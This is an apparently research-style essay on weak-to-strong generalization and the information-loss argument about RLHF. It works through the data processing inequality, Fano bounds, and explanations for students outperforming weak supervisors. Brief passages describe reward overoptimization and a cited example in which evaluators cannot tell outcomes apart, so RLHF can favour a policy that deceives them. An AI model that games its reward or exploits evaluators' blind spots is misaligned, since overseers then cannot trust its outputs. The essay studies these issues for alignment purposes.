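# Weak-to-strong generalization as a counterexample to information loss from supervisors

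## The information-loss argument and the experiments that seem to contradict it

Weak-to-strong generalization is the finding that a large language model trained on the answers of a smaller, less accurate model usually ends up more accurate than the smaller model. The large model has already learned from a huge body of text before researchers fine-tune it (train it a little further) on those answers. The finding matters in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to act as people intend, because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are.

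A student that outperforms its teacher also looks like a counterexample to the information-loss argument, which says that a trained AI system can be no better informed about human values than its supervision signal. The system learns what people value from that signal, which might be ratings or a numerical score. If the signal leaves out a distinction that people care about, later training steps cannot restore it, because they have only the signal to work from.

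### From human judgments to a trained policy

The argument's usual target is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made ChatGPT possible. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to those preferences. Third, they have the language model, now called the policy, write responses, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. InstructGPT, the early OpenAI model that established this three-step process, used about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the second and 31,000 for the third.

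Developers now combine RLHF with other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They still use RLHF to teach preferences that nobody can write down as a rule, which is why the information-loss argument applies to that stage.

A reward model is usually a language model with one alteration: a small extra layer turns its internal representation of a prompt and response into a single number. The human raters never supply that number. They compare two responses and pick one, and training adjusts the scores until they account for the picks. The standard link between scores and picks is the Bradley-Terry model, which Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use in this form:

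probability that a rater prefers A to B = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88.

The policy's training objective has two parts:

average score of the policy's responses − β × KL(policy, reference policy)

The reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference policy's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Lambert explains the penalty by noting that the policy starts as a strong pretrained model with many abilities, and that if training for a higher score moves it too far from that start, the score can keep rising while real quality stalls or falls (overoptimization).

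*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole RLHF pipeline as an autoencoder, a system that compresses data and then reconstructs it. Collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model is the encoding step, which compresses human preferences into a scoring function. Reinforcement learning is the decoding step, which reconstructs behaviour from the scores. The aim is for the resulting behaviour to match the original preferences.

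Qiu and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the behaviour of an idealized person who acts in perfect accord with collective human preferences, provided that uncertainty about the reward model's score differences shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate and that the reinforcement learning step finds the true optimum of a suitably regularized objective. The proof also assumes, generously, that each human judgment equals the true difference in value plus noise centred on zero, which averages out with enough data. The information-loss argument concerns judgments that all lack the same information, so collecting more of them would not supply it.

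### The data processing inequality

Information theory has an exact version of "you cannot put it back". It starts from entropy, written H(X), which measures uncertainty about a quantity X in bits; a fair coin toss carries one bit. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, a set of university lecture notes, defines the mutual information between X and Y as

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, for someone who knows Y. Mutual information is therefore the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero when the two are independent.

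Three quantities form a Markov chain, X → Y → Z, when X and Z are independent given Y. Someone who already knows Y then learns nothing more about X from Z, so Y and Z together carry exactly as much information about X as Y alone. Z alone cannot carry more information about X than Y and Z together, so I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), which is the data processing inequality.

Now let V stand for human values, R for the reward model and P for the policy. Had people's values been different, they would have given different comparisons, which would have produced a different reward model and so a different policy. If V affects P only through R, then V → R → P is a Markov chain and

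I(V;P) ≤ I(V;R)

No amount of further training changes this, and neither does a bigger policy.

A one-bit example illustrates the inequality. Let V be which of two responses is better, with each equally likely. A scorer that identifies the better response eight times in ten carries about 0.28 bits of information about V. If the policy follows the scorer's verdict but reverses it one time in ten, it picks the better response 74% of the time and carries about 0.17 bits. Cleaner optimization could raise this to 0.28 bits, but no higher.

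The loss is greatest when the scorer cannot tell the responses apart. For example, two summaries of a contract may be equally fluent, but one is faithful and the other contains an invented clause. A rater who has not seen the contract has no reason to prefer either, and a reward model that learns from such raters gives both the same score. Because the score is the same whichever summary is faithful, I(V;R) is zero, and if the chain holds, I(V;P) is zero as well. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) works through a similar formal example. Two outcomes look identical to the human evaluator, so the evaluator's choices cannot distinguish them, and RLHF is pushed toward inferring the same reward for both. The policy that maximizes the inferred reward can then be worse, by the evaluator's own true values, than another available policy.

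Compression alone does not do this damage. In one of Tulsiani's exercises, a coin of unknown bias is tossed repeatedly. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it contains all the information the full sequence has about the bias, even though it leaves out the order. A reward model may likewise reduce a vast number of comparisons to one score per response without losing anything that matters, as long as responses that differ in value still get different scores.

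The same inequality applies at other points in the pipeline. In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) applies it before any model is involved, to the steps from a person's values to their judgment and from their judgment to their feedback, and derives a lower bound on the error that extra labels cannot remove. Swamy and colleagues apply it to the reward model. They point out that information can only be lost between the preference data and the reward model, and that the responses a policy generates during its own training add no information.

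They raise the point because it seems to conflict with practice. Training a policy directly on the preference data would skip the lossy step, yet training a reward model first tends to work better. They find the most support for the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than producing one. A simple judge is easy to learn from limited data, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that are optimal for some simple judge. This is consistent with the inequality, because the gain comes from making better use of the information in the data. The same may be true when other trained systems turn out better than expected.

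### The strict reading

People often simplify the information-loss argument to the claim that a student can be no better than its supervisor. The one-bit case makes this plausible. Someone who has only the scorer's verdict, and knows that it is right eight times in ten, can do no better than follow it.

A second argument leads to the same prediction. A large model has more capacity than a small one, so it can presumably represent whatever the small model computes. Given enough of the small model's answers, it should learn to reproduce the small model's behaviour, including its errors. *Weak to Strong Generalization* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this the naive Bayesian perspective and treats it as the puzzle to solve.

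The strict reading goes beyond the inequality because mutual information is different from accuracy. A scorer that always picks the worse response still carries the full bit of information, and a student that learned to reverse its choices would always be right without violating any theorem. A student that scores higher than its supervisor therefore refutes the strict reading, but it takes more work to establish whether it also refutes the inequality or the assumption the inequality is applied under.

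### The weak-to-strong experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out to study how humans might supervise models more capable than themselves. Such models did not exist to experiment on, so the researchers, then at OpenAI, put a small model in the human's place. For each task they did three things:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on the true labels. This is the weak supervisor. Its predictions on a fresh set of examples, errors and all, are the weak labels.
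2. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on the weak labels. This is the strong student, and its fine-tuning includes no true labels.
3. They fine-tuned the same large model on true labels instead, which gives the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task with good supervision.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. They were tested on three kinds of task: 22 language datasets converted to two-way classification, covering topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment; chess puzzles that require finding the best move; and predicting human preferences between ChatGPT responses. The last task is reward modeling, the half of RLHF that encodes human preferences in a model. Burns and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning step and aimed for accurate reward models.

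The true labels come back at the end, for grading. The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 72% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. The PGR is 1 if the student matches the ceiling, 0 if it only matches the supervisor, and negative if it does worse than the supervisor. Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show the size of the gap. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 61%, a student at 60.6% also has a PGR of 0.6.

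The student is fine-tuned to predict the weak labels, and if it predicted them perfectly, it would repeat all of the supervisor's mistakes and have a PGR of zero. Burns and colleagues say that with unlimited data, simple fine-tuning on weak labels should end in perfect imitation. Yet they found that students beat their supervisors in virtually every setting they tried, and the open-source research group EleutherAI found the same with other models on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement.

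Researchers still use the design. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it is the test problem for a team of AI agents that try to invent training methods that raise the PGR. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account of that project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, pairs a teacher of half a billion parameters with a student of four billion. Anthropic describes a student that is only as good as its teacher as the worst case, whereas the strict reading of the information-loss argument makes it the best case.

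### What would make this a counterexample

The inequality applies only if the student gets all its information about the right answers from the weak labels. Burns and colleagues doubt that their students meet this condition. They suggest that a strong pretrained model should already represent the tasks well, so the supervisor only needs to elicit what the model has already learned. They also warn that the pretraining text contains a lot of human-level work, which may make eliciting it artificially easy. If they are right, the experiments don't satisfy a premise of the information-loss argument, so they don't contradict the inequality.

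That would explain where the extra accuracy could come from, but not why a student trained to copy its supervisor fails to do so. The answer must depend on whether the supervisor's errors follow a pattern that the student can learn, and it may also depend on scale. *Weak to Strong Generalization* argues that the effect must break down at some point as the gap between student and supervisor widens, because a strong enough student with enough data will learn the supervisor's mistakes too.

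In the preference experiments, the weak supervisor stands in for the human rater, and the strong student is a reward model. The information-loss argument is mainly about the next step in RLHF, where the reward model supervises the policy. Training at that step pushes the policy toward whatever responses score highest, rather than fitting it to labels on a fixed set of examples, and a response can score highly because the reward model is wrong about it. It is unclear whether an advantage that appears when a model learns from flawed labels survives when a policy optimizes against a flawed score.

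## The assumption on which the argument rests

The data processing inequality is a theorem, so an experiment can't refute it and can only show that a particular system doesn't meet its conditions. Two authors have turned the information-loss argument into explicit lower bounds on a learner's error, and their proofs make it fairly easy to see which condition the weak-to-strong experiments violate.

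### Cao's error floor

Cao treats the steps from a person's values to their feedback, in a context such as a prompt, as a channel. The channel's capacity is the most information about those values that can reach the feedback.

To get from lost information to errors, Cao uses Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call the oldest and arguably still the most versatile tool for proving results of this kind. Imagine a list of possible targets (different things the person might value). Someone picks one at random, and a learner who sees only the feedback has to name it. If singling out one item takes much more information than the feedback carries, the learner must often be wrong. Cao's version is

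expected loss ≥ (ε + Δ) × (1 − (I + log 2) / log M)

where

- M is the number of possible targets, so log M is the learner's uncertainty before any feedback arrives. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is bits, and 1,024 targets amount to 10 bits.
- I is the information the feedback carries about the target. Cao puts the channel's capacity here, since I can't exceed it.
- log 2 is one bit. It allows for the uncertainty about whether the learner's guess is right, which is never more than one bit.
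- ε is the loss that may remain even when the learner picks the right target, and Δ is the least that a wrong target adds to it.

If the right-hand side comes out negative, the floor is zero.

If ε = 0 and Δ = 1, the loss is the share of wrong answers. With 1,024 possible targets and 4 bits of feedback, the lower bound on the loss is 1 − (4 + 1)/10 = 0.5, so no learner can be right more than half the time. This bound is close to the best possible, because feedback that gives the right target half the time and a random wrong one otherwise carries almost exactly 4 bits.

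The number of labels does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that collecting more of them cannot lower the floor. This is because every example in Cao's model has its own target and its own feedback, so new labels bring new targets. If all the labels concern a single target, such as one person's stable values, information can add up from label to label. Scarlett and Cevher calculate that identifying one of M targets takes roughly log₂ M yes-or-no observations, or about ten for 1,024 targets. Labels that are right 80% of the time carry 0.28 bits each, so it would take at least 36 of them. Cao's conclusion does hold for a distinction that every rater misses, since no label adds any information about it.

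### What the proof leaves out

In Fano's inequality, the uncertainty that remains is the initial uncertainty minus the information in the feedback. Cao sets the initial uncertainty at log M, which is correct only if all M targets are equally likely and the learner has no other clue about which one it faces. The proof guarantees this by drawing the target uniformly from the list, independently of the context. Because this removes prior knowledge before the calculation begins, the proof doesn't show that prior knowledge is useless.

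If pretraining has instead already narrowed the 1,024 targets to 32, the starting uncertainty is 5 bits, and the same 4 bits of feedback give a floor of 1 − (4 + 1)/5 = 0.

A floor of zero means only that this formula no longer rules anything out, so some error may still be unavoidable. The fuller form of Fano's inequality, which Scarlett and Cevher also give, leaves out the rounding that produces the "log 2" term. For 32 targets and 4 bits, it still requires an error rate of at least about 10%.

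The 4 bits also have to concern something the prior left open, and they help only to the extent that they do. Suppose the 1,024 targets fall into 32 groups of 32. If pretraining identifies the group and the feedback also concerns only the group, the feedback adds nothing. The learner then has to guess among 32 targets and is wrong 97% of the time.

This needs no new mathematics, because Scarlett and Cevher already state a conditional version of Fano's inequality for learners with side information. This version replaces M with the number of targets still possible given what the learner knows.

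One can defend Cao's choice as a worst case. Whatever pretraining has settled, someone could list targets that it leaves equally plausible, and the bound applies to that list. That seems right, but M then counts only the possibilities that remain after pretraining, which may be far fewer than the full variety of human values.

Independence from the context is harder to defend. In the example of the two contract summaries, one faithful and one with an invented clause, the context includes the contract, which settles which summary is faithful. The other half of Cao's analysis, an upper bound on error, does have a term for what the context reveals about the target, and Cao accepts that when this term is large, the capacity of the feedback channel may not matter most. Cao also argues that limited human feedback limits how informative a prior can be. That would be true of a prior built from earlier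 rounds of the same feedback, but pretraining text does not pass through that channel.

### A floor for learners that depend on human supervision

*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) argues for a more general limit. If human supervision is not sufficient for the target, meaning that it omits something relevant, then the error of any learner dominated by that supervision exceeds the best achievable error by at least some fixed positive amount. A bigger model or more data does not remove this excess, which the paper traces to noise in the annotations, distortions in people's preferences, and the limits of what people can put into words.

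The theorem comes with three assumptions:

1. Everything the learner finds out about the target comes through human supervision, or at least the dominant part does.
2. Training succeeds completely, so the learner ends at the best possible fit to the supervision.
3. The best possible fit to the supervision is worse than the true optimum by a positive amount.

The proof uses only assumptions 2 and 3, and the conclusion follows from them almost immediately. If training reaches the best fit, and the best fit falls short, then the trained model falls short. The assumption about sources matters because it is the reason to believe that the other two describe a real system. If a learner has another source of information about the target, there is no particular reason to expect the same result that the supervision alone would produce.

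Weak-to-strong students violate the assumption about sources because they have a prior that did not come from the weak supervisor. They also violate the assumption of perfect training, which matters because a bound on the student's error in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) implies that a student with infinite data and a perfect fit to the weak labels would fall back to the weak model's level.

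Rodriguez Dominguez states that the framework applies only where human supervision is the primary source of information about the target, and expects other sources, such as retrieval or running a program, to lower the floor or remove it. Whether pretraining is one of those other sources depends on what "human supervision" covers. The paper opens by describing language models as trained mainly on human-generated data and feedback, which suggests that pretraining text counts as human supervision too. The caveat that Burns and colleagues attach to their own experiments, about human-level work in the pretraining text, also suggests this.

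The weak-to-strong results do not contradict the theorem under this broad definition. The weak labels are only a small part of the human supervision the student receives, so it can outperform the weak supervisor without outperforming the human channel as a whole. But the broad definition does not support the claim that a policy can be no better informed than its reward model. That claim requires the narrow definition, which counts only the labels or scores as supervision, and under that definition pretraining is a second route by which information reaches the model.

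### Adding the second route

Write V for what people value, L for the labels, and K for the prior. The chain rule for mutual information splits what L and K jointly reveal about V into two parts:

I(V; L, K) = I(V; L) + I(V; K | L)

The last term is what the prior adds for someone who already has the labels. It is never negative. If it is zero, the labels might as well be the student's only source, and the original inequality applies. If it is positive, the correct limit is higher:

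I(V; student) ≤ I(V; L, K)

This is still the data processing inequality. Scarlett and Cevher list three variants of it, and this one applies when the learner's estimate depends on other inputs as well as the observations.

A small example shows how large the last term can be. Let V be the answer key to 100 yes-or-no questions, with every possible key equally likely, so V contains 100 bits. The supervisor gets each answer right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Its labels carry about 28 bits of information about V, and someone who has only the labels can't expect to get more than 80% of the answers right.

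Now suppose the student has a prior from pretraining, which has correctly sorted the questions into two groups by answer, but the student doesn't know which group is "yes". Without labels, it would still have to guess at random on any single question. With labels, it can choose the assignment of answers to groups that matches most of them. Eleven labels would be enough to get this right about 99% of the time, and a hundred make it all but certain. The student then answers every question correctly, even though its supervisor gets one in five wrong. The labels contributed 28 bits and the prior the remaining 72.

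The example is contrived. Real priors are messier, and real supervisors tend to make related mistakes. But it illustrates what Burns and colleagues mean by eliciting what the model already knows. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the mechanism in similar terms, with pretraining letting the student treat weak labels as noisy evidence in a kind of implicit Bayesian inference.

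Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a result of this type for reward models. In their setting the reward for a task depends on one direction in a space of d dimensions. Pretraining has told the strong model that the direction lies in a smaller subspace of s dimensions, but not which direction it is. The number of training examples the strong model needs then grows roughly as s to the power 1.5 and doesn't depend on d, whereas a learner without that knowledge needs at least on the order of d examples. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 1,000 examples against 10,000. The student beats an information-theoretic lower bound, and nothing paradoxical has happened, because the bound is for learners who start from nothing. (The theorem does not show the student becoming more accurate than its supervisor.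 Its guarantee stops improving at a level that the weak model's own errors help to set.)

The same correction applies to the chain from values to reward model to policy. The policy starts as the reference policy, which has its own pretraining, so I(V; P) is at most the information about V that the reward model and the reference policy jointly contain. This limit doesn't determine how much of that information remains after reinforcement learning.

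### Can a model's own signals add information?

Rodriguez Dominguez also claims that model-generated signals add no fundamentally new information to human supervision. On this view, mixing them in can reduce variance but does not remove the distortions.

The chain rule shows when this is true. If a model has learned about V only from the labels L and then labels a million new examples, the new labels depend on V only through L, so they add no information about V for anyone who already has L. But if the model that generates the signals has had its own pretraining, its outputs depend on K as well as L, and they can give a learner information about V that is missing from the human labels.

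In one of the same paper's experiments, Rodriguez Dominguez trains small reward models on human comparisons and then mixes their scores with those of a supposedly independent "auxiliary" source. That source is TinyLlama, a pretrained chat model with 1.1 billion parameters, which scores a response by the probability it assigns to the text. TinyLlama was itself trained on human writing, so either it should not count as an auxiliary source or the claim that signals from such models can never add anything new is too strong.

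*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection. Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who can work out every consequence of the data, and real learners can't do this. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, used no human games. It started from a short set of rules and reached superhuman play by playing against itself. In Shannon's sense it gained almost no information, since everything it learned already followed from the rules and the training algorithm, but Finzi and colleagues argue that an account on which AlphaZero learned almost nothing leaves out something important. They propose a new measure, epiplexity, for the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, and they show that computation can increase it.

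A model's own signals may well help a real student, even when they derive entirely from labels the student already has. This doesn't refute the information-loss argument, because computation can only bring out what the data imply. If two different sets of values would have produced exactly the same data, no amount of computation will reveal which set is the true one.

### Accuracy is not information

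All these results limit information, while the weak-to-strong experiments measure accuracy. The two differ most for the scorer that always picks the worse response, which has 0% accuracy but loses no information. Its answers are useful only to someone who knows they are reversed, and that knowledge has to come from something other than the labels, possibly the prior.

Less extreme supervisors with the same accuracy can also differ a lot in how much information they provide. *Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification* (2021) calculates that a two-way classifier with 70% accuracy may transmit anything from 0.12 to 0.4 bits per answer, depending on how its confidence varies. The low figure is for a classifier that is 70% sure of every answer, and the high figure is for one that is certain and right on 40% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. A student who sees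 how confident the second classifier is in each answer can ignore the guesses. In the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns and colleagues give their students soft labels, which are probabilities rather than bare verdicts, so the labels may carry more information than the supervisor's accuracy suggests.

The difference is also a problem for Rodriguez Dominguez's experiments. The main test uses 1,000 human comparisons for training and 300 for evaluation. The smallest reward model, BERT-tiny, agrees with the human choice 39.9% of the time when it learns from human labels alone, and 45.8% of the time when TinyLlama's scores are mixed in. Both results are below the 50% expected from random guessing, as are those of the other reward models. Rodriguez Dominguez counts the increase as a gain from auxiliary information, but reversing BERT-tiny's choices would give 60% agreement with human labels alone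 and only 54% with the mixture. If the errors are equally common in both directions, the human-only model carries about 0.03 bits per comparison and the mixture about 0.005, so the mixing destroyed information. On 300 comparisons, 39.9% is too far below 50% to be a likely accident, and it looks more like a fault in the set-up than a limit on human supervision.

The results on larger training sets also show no floor. RoBERTa-base, the largest of the three reward models, rises from 34.9% with 2,000 comparisons to 45.7% with 16,000, and is still improving at that point. With 8,000 comparisons, all three models do slightly better with human labels alone than with the mixture.

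The clearest success is on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy rises from 69.6% with the human channel alone to 100% as weight shifts to the auxiliary source. But the auxiliary source in this test checks against the correct answer, so the result was almost guaranteed. A similar test on programming problems gives 48.1% for both the human channel and the mixture, which Rodriguez Dominguez attributes to how the scores were rescaled. The experiments therefore add little to the case for the floor, which rests on the theorem and its assumptions.

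### A floor can lie above the supervisor's level

Even where a positive floor exists, it limits how close the learner can get to the optimum, not whether it can beat its supervisor. In the earlier example, the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the strong ceiling 80%. All three scores are compatible with a floor that keeps every learner at least 10 points short of a perfect score. We would expect a PGR between 0 and 1 from a student that beats its supervisor but falls short of what better supervision would achieve. Even a PGR of 1 would not refute the floor, because the strong ceiling is usually below 100%.

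The floor is at the supervisor's level only if the student can do no better than copy the supervisor. That would be true of a student that learned to reproduce a weak model's labels perfectly, on new inputs as well as the ones it was trained on.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive a case where the floor on the student's error lies strictly between the supervisor's error and zero. Their supervisor and student are both two-layer networks with a random first layer, and the student is stronger only in being wider. For some targets the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so when the supervisor's error shrinks by a factor of 10, the student's shrinks by a factor of about 100. This matches a general lower bound from earlier work, so students in this setting cannot do better.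 In other regimes the improvement is smaller or absent.

These networks are not pretrained. The student outperforms its supervisor because its architecture and the length of its training let it learn the true pattern in the labels before it learns the supervisor's errors. It needs no second source of data about the target, and I(V; student) ≤ I(V; L) may hold throughout. A student outperforming its supervisor is therefore not by itself evidence that information about the target reached it by a second route. For language models, that claim has to rest on evidence of what pretraining contributes.

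### Which readings survive

A student can be better than its supervisor, even without pretraining, so the strict reading is false. The inequality is true for a student that learns about values only from its labels, but it does not apply to the language models in the weak-to-strong experiments or to a policy that starts from a pretrained model.

The information-loss argument holds only for the labels and the prior taken together. If both lack a distinction, the student cannot recover it, however large the student is or however long it trains. If only the labels lack it, the inequality allows the student to act on the distinction but doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, a model that has read a contract may be able to identify which of two summaries contains an invented clause, but labels that treat the summaries alike don't train it to prefer the faithful one.

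## Why a student does not copy all of its supervisor's errors

Fine-tuning on weak labels trains a student to agree with its weak supervisor. Knowledge from pretraining doesn't by itself explain why the student would depart from those labels, because even a student that could produce the right answer would do better in training by giving the supervisor's answer. Most departures have one of two causes. Some of the supervisor's errors follow no pattern that the student can learn, so they cancel out over many labels. Others follow a pattern that the student can't reproduce, or can reproduce only by disagreeing with the supervisor elsewhere.

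### Random errors average out

Suppose a supervisor labels 25 similar cases that all have the same right answer, and each label has an independent 70% chance of being right. If nothing in the cases helps the student predict the errors, its best fit is to assign all 25 the answer that most of the labels have. There is about a 98% chance that at least 13 of the labels are right, so the student's expected accuracy is about 98%, compared with the supervisor's 70%.

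The information-loss argument allows this. The information was in the labels all along, and the student pooled it.

If the error rate stays at 30% but the errors are systematic, the supervisor mislabels every case of certain kinds. All 25 labels are then right in 70% of the groups and wrong in the other 30%, so the majority vote is right 70% of the time, no more often than the supervisor.

Voting also fails when the right answer doesn't get the most votes, as when raters choose between two summaries of a contract they haven't seen.

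Whether an error counts as random depends on the student as well as the supervisor. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that a weak model's label is a fixed function of the input, with no separate source of noise. The model's errors are random only to a particular student that cannot find a pattern in them with the features and number of labels it has.

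Burns and colleagues compared systematic and random label errors using linear classifiers fitted to a GPT-4-family model's internal representation of science questions. The weak supervisor could use only some of the features and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it barely improved on it. The researchers then randomly flipped enough correct labels to match the supervisor's accuracy, and the student trained on these became far more accurate than its labels. When they added random flips to a weak classifier's labels, the student ended up about as accurate as the weak classifier had been before the flips, so it removed the added noise but kept the systematic errors.

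### Chess models that outplay the people they imitate

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found the averaging effect in models that learned chess purely by imitation. They trained networks of 50 million parameters to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess, leaving out games by players rated above a cap. The networks saw moves and results but were not given the players' ratings or the rules of chess. With a cap of either 1000 or 1300, the networks reached a rating of about 1500.

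They did so only at low temperature. Temperature controls how a model chooses among possible moves. At temperature 1, the model plays each move, including blunders, as often as it predicts a human would. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an exact imitator can't beat the best player in its data, provided that all the players contribute equally in every position. This is because its expected result is the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best player's.

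Near temperature zero, the model always plays the move it considers most probable, which amounts to a majority vote among the players. If a player finds the best of 20 legal moves half the time and otherwise moves at random, they play the best move 52.5% of the time. A model that imitates this player exactly does the same, but at low temperature it plays the best move every time.

A classifier graded on its most probable answer in effect takes a majority vote of its supervisor's labels. It may learn that the supervisor says "yes" to a certain kind of question 70% of the time, and still answer "yes" every time. A student can therefore predict its supervisor's error rate accurately without sharing it.

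In the chess experiments, lowering the temperature from 1 to nearly zero raised the share of moves matching the first choice of Stockfish, a strong chess program, from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points on average, with much larger gains in a few positions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger gains occur in positions where weak players blunder in different ways.

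The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety, and they found that moves in common positions varied less in that dataset than in the two with lower caps. On their account, a 1000-rated player resembles a noisy 1500-rated player, but a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. Voting does not remove weaknesses that all the players share. They also caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find ideas no human expert would think of.

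### A student that could imitate but doesn't

Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a student can generalize far better than its supervisor even when it can represent the supervisor exactly and fits every weak label.

The supervisor and the student are both linear classifiers with many more features than training examples. The supervisor learns from a few true labels, and the student learns from a larger number of labels produced by the supervisor. Each model is the classifier with the smallest coefficients among those that fit all its training labels. The student's features give more prominence to the direction that determines the true label. As the problem grows, the supervisor's accuracy falls toward 50%, while the student's rises toward 100% if the number of supervisor-produced labels is within a certain range.

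The proof splits the student's output on a new input into a part that follows the truth and a part that behaves like independent noise. If λ is the ratio of the first to the second, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(λ)/π

This gives 50% for λ = 0, 75% for λ = 1 and about 97% for λ = 10. The supervisor's labels are slightly more often right than wrong, and over many labels this small advantage adds up along the prominent direction. Whatever else the student memorizes to fit individual labels is spread over a huge number of minor features and has little effect on new inputs. Statisticians call this benign overfitting.

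The supervisor's errors here follow an exact rule that the student could express, but there are too few labels to determine the rule, so the errors act as if they were random. With even fewer labels, the student does no better than guessing. The proof stops applying when there are too many labels, and Wu and Sahai expect a student trained by gradient descent to start imitating the supervisor once its labels far outnumber its features.

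*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a small numerical example of the same effect. The weak supervisor's main feature is the true label mixed with noise, while the strong student's main feature is the label itself. At one noise level, the supervisor's mean squared error is about 0.40. The student fits its training labels almost perfectly, yet its error on new inputs is only about 0.16. The mean squared difference between the two models on those inputs is 0.24, which equals the gap between their errors.

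### Errors the student cannot fit

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) explains where that equality comes from. Under certain conditions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit, which is the difference that remains between the trained student's predictions and the weak labels.

Let t be the true answer, w the supervisor's prediction and s the trained student's prediction, and let E denote the average over inputs. The theorem assumes that

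- error is the squared difference,
- the functions available to the student form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two of them is also available,
- the true function is one of them, and
- training finds the available function closest to the supervisor.

Now move the student a small fraction a of the way toward the truth. The blend s + a(t − s) is also available, so it can't be closer to the supervisor than s is:

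E[(s + a(t − s) − w)²] ≥ E[(s − w)²]

Expanding the square, cancelling and dividing by a leaves

2E[(t − s)(s − w)] + aE[(t − s)²] ≥ 0

Since a can be as small as we like, the first term can't be negative. The supervisor's error expands into

E[(t − w)²] = E[(t − s)²] + E[(s − w)²] + 2E[(t − s)(s − w)]

and dropping the last term, which is zero or positive, gives

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

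Geometrically, the student is the supervisor's projection onto the set of functions the student can learn. Suppose each function is a pair of numbers and error is the squared distance between pairs. The target is (1, 0), the supervisor is (0.6, 0.8), and the student can only produce pairs whose second number is 0.

- The supervisor's error is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80.
- The closest point to the supervisor on the first axis is (0.6, 0), so that is what the student learns.
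- The misfit is 0.8² = 0.64.
- The student's error is 0.4² = 0.16, which equals 0.80 − 0.64.

A supervisor at about (0.106, 0) is also 0.80 from the target in squared distance, but its error lies along the first axis. The student can match this supervisor exactly, so the misfit is zero and the student copies the whole error of 0.80. The previous supervisor is equally inaccurate but a much better teacher for this student.

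The projection can only discard part of the labels, so it adds no information about the target to them. Accuracy improves because the discarded part was all error.

The convexity condition holds if training adjusts only a model's final linear layer, which is a common way to adapt a pretrained network. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a limited number of labels and a target that the student can approximate closely but not match exactly. This version adds error terms that shrink as the number of labels grows and the student's representation improves.

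Misfit is not worth maximizing for its own sake. A badly trained student also disagrees with its labels, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it because it isn't the closest available function to the supervisor.

### Errors that cost agreement elsewhere

A fully fine-tuned language model can represent nearly any pattern of answers, so few errors are impossible for it to copy. Lang and colleagues study a looser constraint, in which the student can copy a mistake only by disagreeing with the supervisor on similar inputs where the supervisor was right.

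Their example is a crude supervisor of film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label. Lang and colleagues use two terms for what a student can gain from such labels:

- Pseudolabel correction means that the student is more accurate than the supervisor on inputs the supervisor labelled.
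- Coverage expansion means that the student does well on inputs the supervisor left unlabelled.

Suppose a supervisor labels reviews containing "incredible" as positive and those containing "horrible" as negative, and leaves the rest unlabelled. A student that only counts words may learn the same rule, which reproduces every label, including the wrong ones, and is useless on the other reviews. A student that uses a pretrained model's representation of the whole text tends to treat paraphrases alike. A favourable review that calls the villain horrible gets the wrong label, but many of its paraphrases use other words or carry the right label. To copy the error, the student has to treat the review differently from its paraphrases or get some of them wrong too.

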